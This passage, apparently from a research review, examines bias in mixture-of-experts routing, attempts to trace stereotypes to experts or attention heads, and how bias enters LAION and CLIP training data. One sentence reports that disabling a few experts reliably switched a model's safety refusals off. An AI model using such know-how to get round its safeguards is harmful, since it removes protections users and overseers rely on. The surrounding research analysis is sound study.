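| English | 86.4% | +0.05% | −0.01% | +0.02% |
| Korean | 10.0% | −0.01% | −0.11% | 0.00% |
| Urdu | 2.7% | −0.23% | −0.31% | −0.10% |
| Swahili | 0.85% | −0.55% | −0.40% | −0.30% |

The rarest language improved most, and English lost almost nothing. The improvement in Swahili is small but statistically significant at every size. At the smallest size, Tarun and colleagues equate COAX's improvements with those from 18.5% more training data, but they couldn't establish that anyone would notice the difference. On a grammar test, the differences were small and went both ways. On a reading test, the comparison model scored around 25%, the score expected from guessing.

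The experiment shows that more concentrated routing can accompany better performance, provided that the experts concerned have learned the language well. In the 3-billion-parameter model without COAX, the four experts that Swahili used most received 4.6% of its selections, compared with 3.1% under perfectly even routing, so Swahili's routing had hardly collapsed. With COAX, its four most-used experts received 12.2%, and the model's loss on Swahili fell.

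Competition with English seems to matter more. Tarun and colleagues trained on eight languages, and on six of them, two pools of experts, one for English and one for everything else, did at least as well as separate pools. Without COAX, the 10.6-billion-parameter model would have needed 2.7% more training data to match the average loss of the two-pool version. When they confined every language to its own experts, average loss for the seven smaller languages was practically the same as with no intervention. So rare languages appear to benefit from some protection against the majority language, combined with access to what other experts have learned from it.

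All of these models were trained on far less data than Qwen3, which was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, and strong concentration might develop only later in training. Still, the evidence so far suggests that low routing entropy is a reason to test a language more carefully but doesn't prove that the model treats it badly.

### Images, text and sound

The same problem arises when one set of experts handles several modalities. Google researchers encountered it in 2022 with LIMoE, a contrastive encoder that sends image and text tokens through the same experts. Tarun and colleagues recount that tokens of the rarer modality can all go to one expert and exceed its capacity. In models that cap the number of tokens per expert, the surplus tokens skip the layer.

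LIMoE adds two terms to the training objective. One encourages the router to make a clear choice for each token. The other penalises the router if all the tokens of one modality, taken together, use fewer than a minimum number of experts. With this second term, spreading the majority modality's tokens across many experts can no longer compensate for sending the minority's to only a few.

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured such compensation in generative vision-language models in *Relax Within, Balance Across*. They split each feed-forward network in dense models into four experts, two of which run per token, and trained the models further with the usual penalty on all tokens together. They measured imbalance as the standard deviation of the experts' loads divided by the mean load, so 0 is perfectly even. In the model derived from Qwen3-VL-4B, imbalance was 0.45 for image tokens and text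 tokens separately, but only 0.27 for both together. Experts that received too many image tokens tended to receive too few text tokens, with a correlation of −0.95.

A balance of this kind holds only for one mixture of inputs. If the layer is perfectly even when images make up a fraction a₀ of the tokens, then at another fraction a each expert's deviation from an even load is

(a − a₀) × (its share of image tokens − its share of text tokens)

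Higher-resolution images produce more tokens. When Wu and colleagues raised the resolution without changing the model, the share of image tokens rose from 49% to 89%, and the imbalance rose from 0.07 to 0.35.

The proposed remedy, ReBA, computes separate penalties for images and text and weights each by its share of the tokens. In the English and Swahili example, this gives 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15 instead of 1.0075. The excess over the minimum of 1 is 20 times as large because the formula now multiplies by the minority's share rather than by its square. In the resolution test, ReBA kept the imbalance below 0.12.

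However, more even loads had little effect on accuracy. The table lists the load imbalance, followed by the average score on standard benchmarks, for four base models.

| Base model | No balancing | All tokens together | Images and text separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.69 / 66.0 | 0.43 / 65.8 | 0.16 / 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.70 / 61.9 | 0.26 / 63.1 | 0.19 / 63.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.65 / 68.5 | 0.21 / 66.8 | 0.16 / 66.6 |
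| InternVL3-8B | 0.66 / 68.7 | 0.20 / 68.2 | 0.15 / 68.2 |

In two of the four models, the version with no balancing scored highest. This is further evidence against treating uneven routing as a harm in itself, although it could do little damage in these models because their experts are pieces of a network that had already learned both modalities, and every token passes through half of each layer. ReBA's clearest benefit was efficiency. At high resolutions, the busiest experts had about a quarter more work with the ordinary penalty than with ReBA, and the other experts would have to wait for them.

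Models that had experts from the start also divide them by modality. Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, passed equal numbers of image patches and text tokens through Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and calculated what share of each expert's work was text. The distribution had two peaks, whereas most experts would be near 50% if modality made no difference to routing. Of the model's 6,144 experts, 462 were between 0% and 5% text and 433 were between 60% and 65%, or about 7% in each peak. Google's Gemma 4 showed a similar split, while the smaller Kimi-VL was closer to a single peak.

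This is specialisation rather than collapse, because neither modality is confined to one or two experts. Wu and colleagues estimate that in a typical layer of the same Qwen3-VL model, images use the equivalent of 76 equally used experts out of 128, and text the equivalent of 61. Both modalities had ample training data.

Some developers now routinely balance expert use separately for each modality. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that keeps two sets of selection biases, one for text and one for images. Eight of its 128 routed experts run per token, so the aim is for each expert to receive a sixteenth of the text tokens and a sixteenth of the image tokens. A combined count would be most likely to miss uneven routing of image tokens early in training, when image-related data made up only 10% to 15% of the total. The model also has one shared expert for text and another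 for images. According to the paper, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also keeps separate biases, whereas Kimi K3 balances all tokens together.

COAX offers rarer modalities extra experts instead of an even spread. Tarun and colleagues tested it on a mixture of 75% text, 12.5% images and 12.5% audio, with preferred pools of experts for images and audio that were about twice their share of the data. Loss on image captioning fell by 0.72% in the smallest model and by 0.25% in the two larger ones. Audio improved in the smallest and largest models, mostly by amounts that could be due to chance, and got slightly worse in the middle one. Text also got 0.23% worse in the middle model, even as images improved.

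### Groups of people

Marsili and colleagues also found that image patches in these models cluster by subject, such as medical scans or satellite pictures, more than by colour or position. If routing depends on a picture's subject, it might also depend on who is in the picture. The most direct test of this used a much simpler kind of model.

Sunhee Hwang's *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization* trains classifiers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "attractive", "male" and "young", to predict the subjective label "attractive". The network is a ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with four experts at the end. Its router runs all four experts and takes a weighted average instead of selecting among them. The fairness measure, a version of equalized odds, is the gap in accuracy between two groups, calculated separately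 for pictures with and without the label and then averaged.

| Model | Gap by sex | Gap by age |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 27.8 points | 16.8 points |
| With four experts | 13.3 points | 22.4 points |
| With four experts and both corrections (FAMoE) | 4.1 points | 8.3 points |

Adding experts halved the gap between men and women but widened the gap between younger and older people by a third. For a second label, "big nose", both gaps narrowed slightly. Experts therefore had no consistent effect on fairness, much as in the comparisons of language models. These differences may not be due to the experts, because Hwang's results table marks the expert model as a new implementation but not the plain ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 figures may come from earlier work with different training settings.

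The router's average weights for each expert differed markedly between groups, and Hwang calls the resulting unfairness "routing-induced bias". To correct for it, FAMoE weights each training picture in inverse proportion to the size of its group, defined by both the label and the sensitive attribute. If the data has a quarter as many men labelled attractive as women labelled attractive, each of those men's pictures counts four times as much. FAMoE also rewards the router for spreading its weight over all four experts for every picture.

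Almost all of the improvement came from reweighting the data. Reweighting alone reduced the gap between the sexes from 13.3 to 4.2 points, and adding the reward for spreading reduced it only to 4.1. There is no measure of variation between training runs, so a change of 0.1 may well be noise. If routing was the main source of the unfairness, correcting it directly should have made a bigger difference. The reward works by making the router less selective. If the reward were strong enough, every expert would receive a weight of 0.25 for every picture, and the router would have no function.

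Hwang did not report a plain ResNet-18 with reweighted data, which might have done just as well without any experts. The score used to pick the best version of each model is meant to combine the fairness gap with accuracy, but the published figures add the gap in percentage points to half the error rate as a fraction. A ten-point loss of accuracy therefore affects the score only as much as a 0.05-point increase in the gap, so versions were chosen almost entirely for fairness. Compared with the uncorrected expert model, accuracy fell by one point for "attractive" and about four points for "big nose".

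Other researchers have used experts to make classifiers fairer. Fair-MoE, from 2025, is a vision-language model for medical images whose experts filter out image patches that carry biased information. FairSMOE, from the same year, uses sparse experts and aims for fairness across several attributes at once, such as sex and age. Developers designed both for fairness, so neither is evidence of what happens when a company adds experts to a generative model to save computation.

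These remedies all need labels, so they would be difficult to apply to groups of people in a generative model. It is always clear whether a token came from an image or from text, and software can identify the language of most documents, but few tokens belong to a group of people. In a sentence about a nurse and her patient, for example, it isn't obvious which words should count toward a separate balancing penalty for women. A developer would first have to find out whether the router responds to such groups at all, which is also the starting point for attempts to trace stereotypes to particular experts.

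## Can stereotypes be traced to particular experts and removed there?

The experts in an MoE are separate parts, so it might be possible to find the ones that produce stereotypes and switch them off. In 2021, Artetxe and colleagues conjectured that sparse models may be "inherently more controllable" than dense ones, for example if developers design specific experts. Disabling experts does seem to control some behaviours. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) cites an experiment in which disabling a small set of experts reliably switched a model's safety refusals on and off.

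Nobody appears to have achieved the same with stereotypes. The fullest attempt is Fairness-Aware Routing Equilibrium (FARE), which Lee and Choi (2026) tested on five MoEs with downloadable weights in *Routing Sensitivity Without Controllability*. The results below come from their October 2026 revision, which adds a third author, Jang, and is retitled *Limited Stereotype Control Through Routing Reweighting in MoE Language Models*. The March 2026 version reported a 4.4-point fall in stereotype preference on OLMoE, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, but the revision did not keep that result.

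### How FARE scores and penalises experts

FARE compares how a model routes prompts with and without a word for a social group. A neutral prompt might begin "The doctor said that", and its demographic versions "The female doctor said that" or "The Muslim doctor said that". The full set combines 16 professions with 41 descriptions and a few sentence openings. FARE records which experts the router selects in each layer as the model processes these prompts.

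They then calculate how strongly each expert e responds to each group g. The activation-rate difference is

ARD = |P(e|g) − P(e)|

where P(e) is the rate at which the router selects the expert on neutral prompts and P(e|g) is the rate on prompts about the group. Pointwise mutual information, in its usual form, uses the ratio of the two rates instead:

PMI = log₂(P(e|g) / P(e))

If an expert's rate rises from 10% to 13%, its ARD is 0.03 and its PMI is 0.38. If a rarely used expert's rate rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, its ARD is only 0.003 but its PMI is 2. PMI therefore picks up rare experts that ARD would miss, but it is unreliable for them. An expert that a group never uses gets a huge negative PMI, whose size depends on the tiny constant the researchers add to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. When they used a more conventional correction, the new full ranking of Qwen3's experts was almost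 unrelated to the old one (a correlation of 0.05), although most of the top eight in each layer stayed the same.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the routing of a whole layer under the two kinds of prompt:

JSD = ½ KL(P_d ‖ M) + ½ KL(P_n ‖ M)

Here P_d and P_n are the distributions over experts for demographic and neutral prompts, M is their average, and KL measures how far one distribution departs from another. In bits, JSD is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no expert in common. JSD gives one number for the whole layer, so it can't distinguish between experts. FARE rescales each measure within a layer before combining them, which cancels JSD out, so the final sensitivity score φ depends only on ARD and PMI.

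To choose layers, FARE penalises the sensitive experts in one layer at a time and divides the reduction in bias by the change in perplexity. It keeps the layers with the best ratios. The results gave little basis for this choice, because in all five models, penalising a single layer increased bias more often than it reduced it, and never changed the result by more than 11 of the 300 sentence pairs in the selection sample.

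In the selected layers, FARE lowers each expert's chance of selection according to its φ. The March version did this by subtracting a penalty from the router's logits before it picked the top k:

new hᵢ = hᵢ − λφᵢ

where λ sets the overall strength. In the four-expert example with logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, suppose expert 2 has a φ of 0.8 and the others have 0. With λ = 1, expert 2's logit falls to 0.2, so the token goes to experts 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 2. The revision is harsher on the most sensitive experts and gives no weight at all to any whose φ is at least 1/λ. In both versions an expert's penalty is the same for every token, whether or not the token has anything to do with people.

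Finally, FARE picks the λ that brings CrowS-Pairs preference closest to 50% on the selection sample without raising perplexity too far. For DeepSeekMoE, that λ was zero, meaning no intervention.

### Rerouting with almost no effect on stereotypes

The table shows the other four models' results on all 1,508 CrowS-Pairs sentence pairs. For comparison, Lee and Choi penalised experts at random and added random noise to the router's logits, three times each. They set the strength of both to match FARE's perplexity as closely as possible.

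| Model | Tokens with a changed expert set | Stereotype preference, before → after | Change with FARE | Change with random penalties | Change with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 99.7% | 68.4 → 67.8 | −0.6 | −0.7 to +0.1 | −0.5 to +0.3 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 17.3% | 67.0 → 66.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 to +0.7 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60.7% | 65.6 → 64.4 | −1.3 | −0.4 to +0.7 | +0.1 to +0.5 |
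| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99.4% | 60.5 → 59.7 | −0.8 | −0.7 to +0.4 | −0.3 to +0.8 |

FARE changed the expert set for nearly every token in OLMoE and Qwen3, but stereotype preference hardly changed. The largest change in preference, in Qwen1.5, was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (uncorrected p = 0.015). In OLMoE and Mixtral, random changes to the routing affected preference about as much as FARE did.

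Rerouting affected individual sentence pairs. In Qwen3, 54 pairs switched from the stereotyped sentence to its counterpart, but 42 switched the other way. If we treat the pairs as independent, these counts make a true reduction of more than about 2.2 points unlikely in any of the four models. Results for single groups changed more, but because of very few pairs. OLMoE's 6.9-point improvement on age comes from six pairs, and its 3.3-point worsening on disability comes from two.

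The intervention may have been too narrow, since FARE selected only one layer in OLMoE and Qwen1.5 and left the experts in all the others available. Lee and Choi therefore blocked up to 30 of the most sensitive experts across the whole network. Stereotype preference changed by at most 1.3 points in any of the five models, and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by at most 1.5. This check is more informative for some models than others, since 30 experts make up 12% of Mixtral's 256 but only 0.5% of Qwen3's 6,144. They also raised λ to 6, twice the highest value they had considered when selecting it. Stereotype preference stayed within 1.3 points of the original, but OLMoE's perplexity rose by up to 45%.

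One condition did reduce stereotype preference substantially, by 6.1 points in OLMoE, but it reversed the intended scoring, so that the experts least sensitive to group words received the largest penalties. This disabled 58 of the 64 experts in the selected layer and raised perplexity from 29.5 to 53.9. Stereotype preference probably fell because the model had become worse at predicting text of any kind. Without the perplexity figure, the drop could have been mistaken for successful debiasing.

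CrowS-Pairs scores only prewritten sentences, so Lee and Choi also had the four models generate text. They used prompts from BOLD, a collection of sentence openings about different groups, and rated the continuations for toxicity with an automatic classifier. They counted negative words in completions of openings such as "People often say that ... people are", with a gender, race or religion filled in. They also measured whether continuations of StereoSet stories shared more words with the stereotyped ending (up to +1) or the anti-stereotyped one (down to −1). Finally, they tried 594 prompts that invite a generalisation about a group, four times each, and counted the answers that contained a negative word.

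| Measure, before → after FARE | OLMoE | Mixtral | Qwen1.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean toxicity, BOLD | 0.0067 → 0.0085 | 0.0040 → 0.0035 | 0.0036 → 0.0040 | 0.0026 → 0.0028 |
| Negative words per completion | 0.145 → 0.159 | 0.150 → 0.168 | 0.200 → 0.223 | 0.114 → 0.127 |
| Overlap with stereotyped ending | −0.028 → −0.034 | −0.047 → −0.048 | −0.040 → −0.034 | −0.047 → −0.058 |
| Answers with a negative word | 10.7% → 10.7% | 7.4% → 7.2% | 8.6% → 9.0% | 6.5% → 5.9% |

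None of these changes was significant after correction. The number of negative words per completion rose slightly in all four models. These measures are crude, since a stereotype need not contain a toxic or negative word, and nobody read the outputs to check. But they show no benefit from FARE that CrowS-Pairs missed.

### Why a response to group words is weak evidence

An expert can respond to the word "female" without contributing to a stereotype. The neutral prompts in FARE have no adjective before the profession, so an expert that handles adjectives will appear sensitive to every group. The demographic prompts are also 1.2 to 1.7 tokens longer on average, and one of their sentence openings has no neutral counterpart. Comparing "the female doctor" with "the male doctor" would remove most of these differences.

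Even that comparison would pick up legitimate knowledge of gender. After "the female doctor", a model should use "she", and an expert that helps it do so will respond strongly to gender. *GKnow* (2026) compares sentences in which a person's gender is a fact with sentences in which only a stereotype suggests it. A Llama model gave the expected gender an average probability of 91% in the factual sentences and 68% in the stereotyped ones. In an Olmo model, one neuron suppressed both female pronouns and the noun "woman". Switching off such a neuron could change correct uses of these words as well as stereotyped ones.

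Experts also do many unrelated things. Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler features, to find the 20 features that best predict when the router selects each expert. They then grouped all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features would fall into one cluster if it had a single subject, and into about 16.6 clusters on average if they were chosen at random. The average was 11.3 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE. One expert responded to C++ programming instructions and also to herbs and spices.

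Load balancing may contribute to this. A batch of training text often covers only a few subjects, but the load-balancing penalty pushes the router to use every expert. The router then has to spread each subject over many experts and give each expert several subjects. Unrelated subjects may also interfere little when they share an expert, because they rarely occur together.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, are more optimistic about interpreting experts. They used a language model to write a one-sentence label for each expert, such as closing brackets in a typesetting language or continuing patent-style text. They tested whether the label could be used to distinguish text on which the expert was active from other text. Most experts scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

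The two groups disagree partly because they graded labels differently. In Herbst and colleagues' test, half of the examples were positive, so answering "active" every time would score 0.67. In Lasy and colleagues' test, 15% were positive, so the same strategy would score 0.26. On this harder test, labels made with Herbst's method averaged 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b, and RouterInterp's labels averaged 0.49. Neither account gives much reason to expect an expert devoted to stereotypes. If experts combine unrelated subjects, removing one will damage other abilities, and if they instead perform narrow linguistic tasks, many of them could contribute a little to the same stereotype.

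All this limits what an auditor can learn from a routing log, which records the experts that processed each token. A log can show that a model routes two groups' tokens differently, that a rare language uses few experts, or that an attempt to change the routing worked, as it did for FARE. But it doesn't record what an expert did with a token. Herbst and colleagues point out that a selected expert may contribute almost nothing, because its output can be close to zero. They instead rank examples by the size of the expert's output multiplied by its router weight. This requires access to the model's activations as well as its routing, and measures only how much an expert contributed, not whether it made the answer more stereotyped.

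### Stereotypes outside the experts

An MoE's experts hold most of its parameters, but every token also passes through word embeddings (the lists of numbers that first represent each token), attention layers and, in some models, shared experts. FARE doesn't change any of these. Studies of dense models suggest that stereotypes could remain in these parts however the router assigns tokens to experts.

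D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, looked for individual neurons that respond more to stereotyped sentences in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Some were hundreds of thousands of times more active on stereotyped words than on alternatives, but a ratio this large can arise when activity on the alternatives is near zero, so it doesn't necessarily indicate a strong response. Removing these neurons one at a time reduced the likelihood of the stereotyped sentence by 0.03% or less on average. The largest reduction is 0.71% in the paper's results table but 2.38% in its text. Between 41% and 51% of the removals made the stereotyped sentence more likely.

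D'Souza then trained a probe, a separate classifier, to recognise stereotyped sentences from the activity in a model's attention layers. Its accuracy was about 73% for GPT-2 Small and 80% for Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the 5% of neurons that helped it most, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Yet removing about 400 of the most important neurons from the models themselves lowered the average StereoSet stereotype score only from 56.0 to 55.9 in GPT-2 and from 58.2 to 57.7 in Llama.

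D'Souza suggests that the information takes many parallel routes through the network, so the rest of the model makes up for the missing neurons. GPT-2's embeddings, before any layer had processed them, were enough to classify 73% of the sentences. A probe on the attention layers did no better, so it may mostly have learned which words tend to appear in stereotyped sentences. For example, a probe can easily tell "dirty" from "clean" whether or not the model associates either word with a group of people.

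Other work on dense models has had more success. In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) searched for attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer, that promote stereotypes. They first taught a model a new word for an invented country whose people have one fixed trait, such as always being late, without changing any other part of the model. They asked the model questions about this country and real ones, and calculated how much each head raised the score of the stereotyped answer relative to the neutral one. They then switched off the heads with the largest effects and had another language model rate the text the modified model wrote about real countries, from 0 for no stereotype to 3 for a strong one. The table covers 12 heads per model that the researchers found only with the help of the invented country.

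| Model | All heads working | 12 random heads off | 12 located heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.49 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.34 | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.15 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.82 |

Switching off the located heads had a larger effect than switching off random ones in all five models, but random removal accounts for a large part of the effect, and for most of it in Llama 3.1 8B. Considerable stereotyping also remained, so Islam and colleagues go too far in concluding that stereotypes depend on a small set of reusable heads rather than being spread throughout the model. Switching off 30 heads also lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by five points. Still, the results suggest that part of a stereotype can be traced to particular heads.

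The outcomes may differ because each method selects its targets differently. *BiasGym* selected heads that pushed the model towards a stereotyped answer. D'Souza's second experiment selected neurons that helped a separate classifier, and FARE selected experts that the router used more or less often when a group word was present. A component can meet either of these last two criteria without affecting the answer. The studies also differ in their models and bias measures, so this explanation needs a direct test. In an MoE, that would mean calculating how much each expert's output favours the stereotyped continuation and removing experts on that basis.

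### What a positive result would require

FARE's failure doesn't prove that control through routing is impossible. Its penalties are fixed for each expert, so they can't apply only when a sentence concerns a particular group. Lee and Choi computed the scores from prompts about gender, race, religion and nationality, but also tested the models on other categories, including age and disability. They used only English, ran each setting once, and compared one base model with four instruction-tuned models. They also didn't set in advance how small an effect would count as no effect.

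Some of the sentence pairs used to choose the layers and λ were also in the final test. This overlap would normally make an intervention look better than it is, so it can't explain why FARE did so little. But it is a reason to distrust the small improvement in Qwen1.5. A new study should select experts on one set of sentences and test them on another.

An audit should also compare editing the chosen experts with editing an equal number of random ones that process about as many tokens, with the same increase in perplexity. Even if editing the chosen experts clearly works better, that might not reveal where the stereotype is located. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that the best possible edits at random places in a model could work as well as retraining the full model to produce the desired behaviour. A successful edit at a chosen place is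 therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is located there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) adds that such an experiment doesn't establish whether the chosen component is necessary or the best one to edit. This may not matter to a developer who only wants less biased output. But an auditor who wants to name the responsible experts would need to show that the effect grows with the strength of the intervention, that boosting the same experts makes stereotypes more common, and that similar edits elsewhere have less effect.

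The improvement would have to appear in generated text as well as in sentence probabilities, and the model would still have to get a person's gender right when the sentence states it. WinoGender and the factual sentences in *GKnow* could test this.

Lee and Choi propose using token-dependent penalties and training the router with fairness in mind. *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization* applied a version of the second idea, along with reweighted training data, to an image classifier, so it remains open whether such training would reduce stereotypes in a language model.

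None of these studies of finished models tests Artetxe and colleagues' own example, which was designing specific experts. The best evidence for that approach comes from *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which used purpose-built models with very small experts. Steering the router towards experts for words about time raised the probability that the next word would be about time from 0.17 to 0.49. The same method increased the probability of discourse words by only 7%. A stereotype may be much harder to confine to a few experts than words about time, which form a distinct part of the vocabulary, because it links ordinary words that the model also uses for other purposes.

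## How does bias get from image and text datasets into a model?

A model's stereotypes usually come from its training data. Researchers can trace them in unusual detail for image models because LAION, a family of public datasets behind many open models, lists the web address and caption of every picture. People put pictures online, websites attach captions, a filter discards most of the pairs, and the model learns associations from the rest. Each step can change who appears in the data and which words accompany them.

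### Pictures and captions from the web

Dataset builders search Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt text, a description that a web page can display or a screen reader can read aloud in place of the image. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) explain in *Who's in and who's out?* that 22% of home-page images on the million most popular websites have no alt text, and that many site owners write it for search engines rather than to describe the image. A caption may therefore repeat a headline or a sales pitch and reveal little about the people in the picture.

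LAION-400M contains 400 million image-text pairs. Soon after its release, Birhane (2021) reported in *Multimodal datasets* that the dataset included pornography, depictions of rape, racist slurs and malign stereotypes.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) later used software to count the people in almost the entire dataset. One program drew a box around each person, and classifiers labelled the perceived gender and race of the 200 million people whose boxes were large enough. About 42% of these boxes showed men and 35% showed women, with the rest mixed or unclear. More than half did not clearly indicate race. About 28% showed white people, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group.

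These labels describe appearance rather than identity, and the racial ones are rough. On 648 test images, two human annotators agreed with each other about race only slightly more (0.654) than they agreed with the classifier (0.638), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Girrbach and colleagues then selected the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of these pictures with its share of the whole dataset.

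| Perceived group | Change in share when the caption mentions crime |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Middle Eastern people's share of the crime-related pictures was thus about three times their share of the dataset. These pictures could show police officers, victims or actors rather than suspects, because a caption may describe the whole scene or the article around it. But a model trained on a picture and its caption can still learn to associate a crime-related word with people who look similar to those shown.

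A larger dataset can contain a higher share of hateful text. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate-speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, a later English dataset of about two billion image-text pairs. The classifier flagged 0.298% of the LAION-400M captions as hateful, aggressive or targeted at a group, compared with 0.344% of the LAION-2B-en captions. The difference is small but well outside sampling error.

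However, size may not be the cause. LAION's builders also loosened their filter between the two releases, and Birhane and colleagues suggest that the larger crawl may have included more low-quality pages. The classifier's scores are also debatable. It gave a hate score of 0.90 out of 1 to a political headline claiming that government spending would go to illegal immigrants.

Filtering out sexual images can leave hateful text in the dataset. LAION scores how explicit each picture is without taking the caption into account. About 0.24% of the captions on pictures rated safe were probably hateful, and some described sexual violence against women even though the photograph was inoffensive.

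### Who passes the filter

Many captions in a raw crawl have little to do with their pictures. To remove these pairs, LAION and the later DataComp used OpenAI's CLIP to compute the similarity between each image and its caption, then discarded every pair below a threshold (0.30 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B-en). CLIP's own associations can therefore affect which pairs are kept. If CLIP places "engineer" closer to pictures of men, an accurately captioned picture of a female engineer is more likely to be discarded than one of a male engineer.

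Hong and colleagues reran this filter on 12.8 million DataComp image-text pairs, keeping the 30% with the highest similarity. In a sample of pictures with a single face, software labelled 42% more faces male than female before filtering and 64% more afterwards. The female share fell from about 41% to 38%. Pictures of girls passed the filter more often than pictures of boys, but pictures of older women passed less often than pictures of older men.

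Language made a bigger difference. English accounted for 35.5% of the raw captions, and 48% of the English captions passed the filter, compared with only about a fifth of those in other languages. English's share must therefore have risen to about 57% after filtering. Captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" also passed less often than captions with other identity words.

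Hong and colleagues use "exclusion amplification" to mean that filtering removes a larger share of data from an already rare group than from others. The pattern doesn't hold for every group. When they sorted faces into racial groups by similarity to reference photographs, Black faces passed the filter most often, followed by Latino, white and Asian faces, even though two thirds of the faces were in the white group.

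The researchers compared the same image-text pairs before and after applying the filter, so the filter must have caused these changes in the dataset. But the comparison doesn't show that a pair fails the filter because of who is in the picture. For example, some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt text. A causal test would involve changing only the person in the picture and scoring the pair again.

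Blurring faces in training images doesn't remove information about gender and race. *DataComp* (2023) describes models trained on filtered images with blurred faces. The models still classified people's gender and race far better than chance, but they mistook 20.7% of the Black men in one test set for women.

### What training rewards

CLIP learns by matching each image in a batch to its own caption. For image i, the loss is

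−log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j, and τ is a learned constant. A second term does the same for each caption. Any cue that helps with the matching reduces the loss, whether or not it has anything to do with the meaning of the caption.

Suppose a portrait shows no uniform or workplace, and one of the captions is "a nurse". If women are 80% of the nurses in the data and 45% of all the people, a woman's portrait is (0.80/0.45) / (0.20/0.55), or 4.9, times as likely as a man's to have that caption. The loss is lowest when the model learns exactly this ratio. With a temperature τ of 0.01, the model can represent it with a difference in similarity of only 0.016.

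If a caption doesn't mention gender, a diffusion model does best in training by reproducing the gender mix in images with similar captions. In principle, both kinds of training reward a model for copying the imbalance in its data, not for exaggerating it.

Girrbach and colleagues tested how closely real models follow their data, using 2,261 social categories such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each category, they calculated the share of women in the LAION-400M pictures whose captions contained the word, ignoring pictures that showed both men and women. They then measured how much closer a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M placed the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. In a linear fit, the share of women in the data accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between categories (R² of 0.57 to 0.71), depending on the test pictures. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, an open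 text-to-image model, they used the share of women in the generated pictures instead, and R² was 0.64 and 0.63.

R² measures how well one set of numbers predicts another, regardless of the strength of the effect, so an R² of 0.6 to 0.7 doesn't mean that the data cause 60% to 70% of the bias. An image generator that doubled every deviation from an even split in its training data would have an R² of 1.

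The result is also only a correlation. Both versions of Stable Diffusion learned from parts of a different collection, LAION-5B, yet LAION-400M predicted their bias about as well as it predicted CLIP's. The two collections probably have similar content, but other large samples of the English-language web might be similar too, so the correlation can't show which data caused the bias. The analysis of racial bias was inconclusive because too few captions accompanied pictures of people who weren't white.

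Comparing models trained on different amounts of data comes closer to an experiment. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) used checkpoints from OpenCLIP, an open project that trains CLIP-type models. The models matched each of 597 standardised portraits to one of eight labels: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person. In the large models, training on LAION-2B-en instead of the smaller LAION-400M increased the probability of "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller models, the probability fell by 20% for Black men and 47% for Latino men. The animal labels became less likely with more data.

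The models differed in more than dataset size. Judging by its name, the large model trained on LAION-2B-en processed 32 billion examples, whereas 32 passes through LAION-400M come to about 13 billion. The looser filter is another possible cause. Because seven of the eight labels are insulting, the test can reveal differences between groups but not how often a model would insult someone in ordinary use.

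### Size, scale and source in CLIP and OpenCLIP

*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) tries to separate the effects of model size, amount of data and source of data. It compares OpenAI's CLIP, trained on a private set of 400 million image-text pairs, with OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M or LAION's two-billion-pair collection. Each was tested with a smaller image encoder (ViT-B/32) and a larger one (ViT-L/14).

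The models chose captions for about 11,000 portraits from FairFace, balanced by race and gender, and 4,934 pictures from PATA of people in scenes such as offices. In one test, the captions included crime-related and non-human labels. A second test measured "communion", or warmth, with captions such as "a photo of a trustworthy person" and "a photo of an untrustworthy person". The third measured "agency", with traits such as powerful and powerless.

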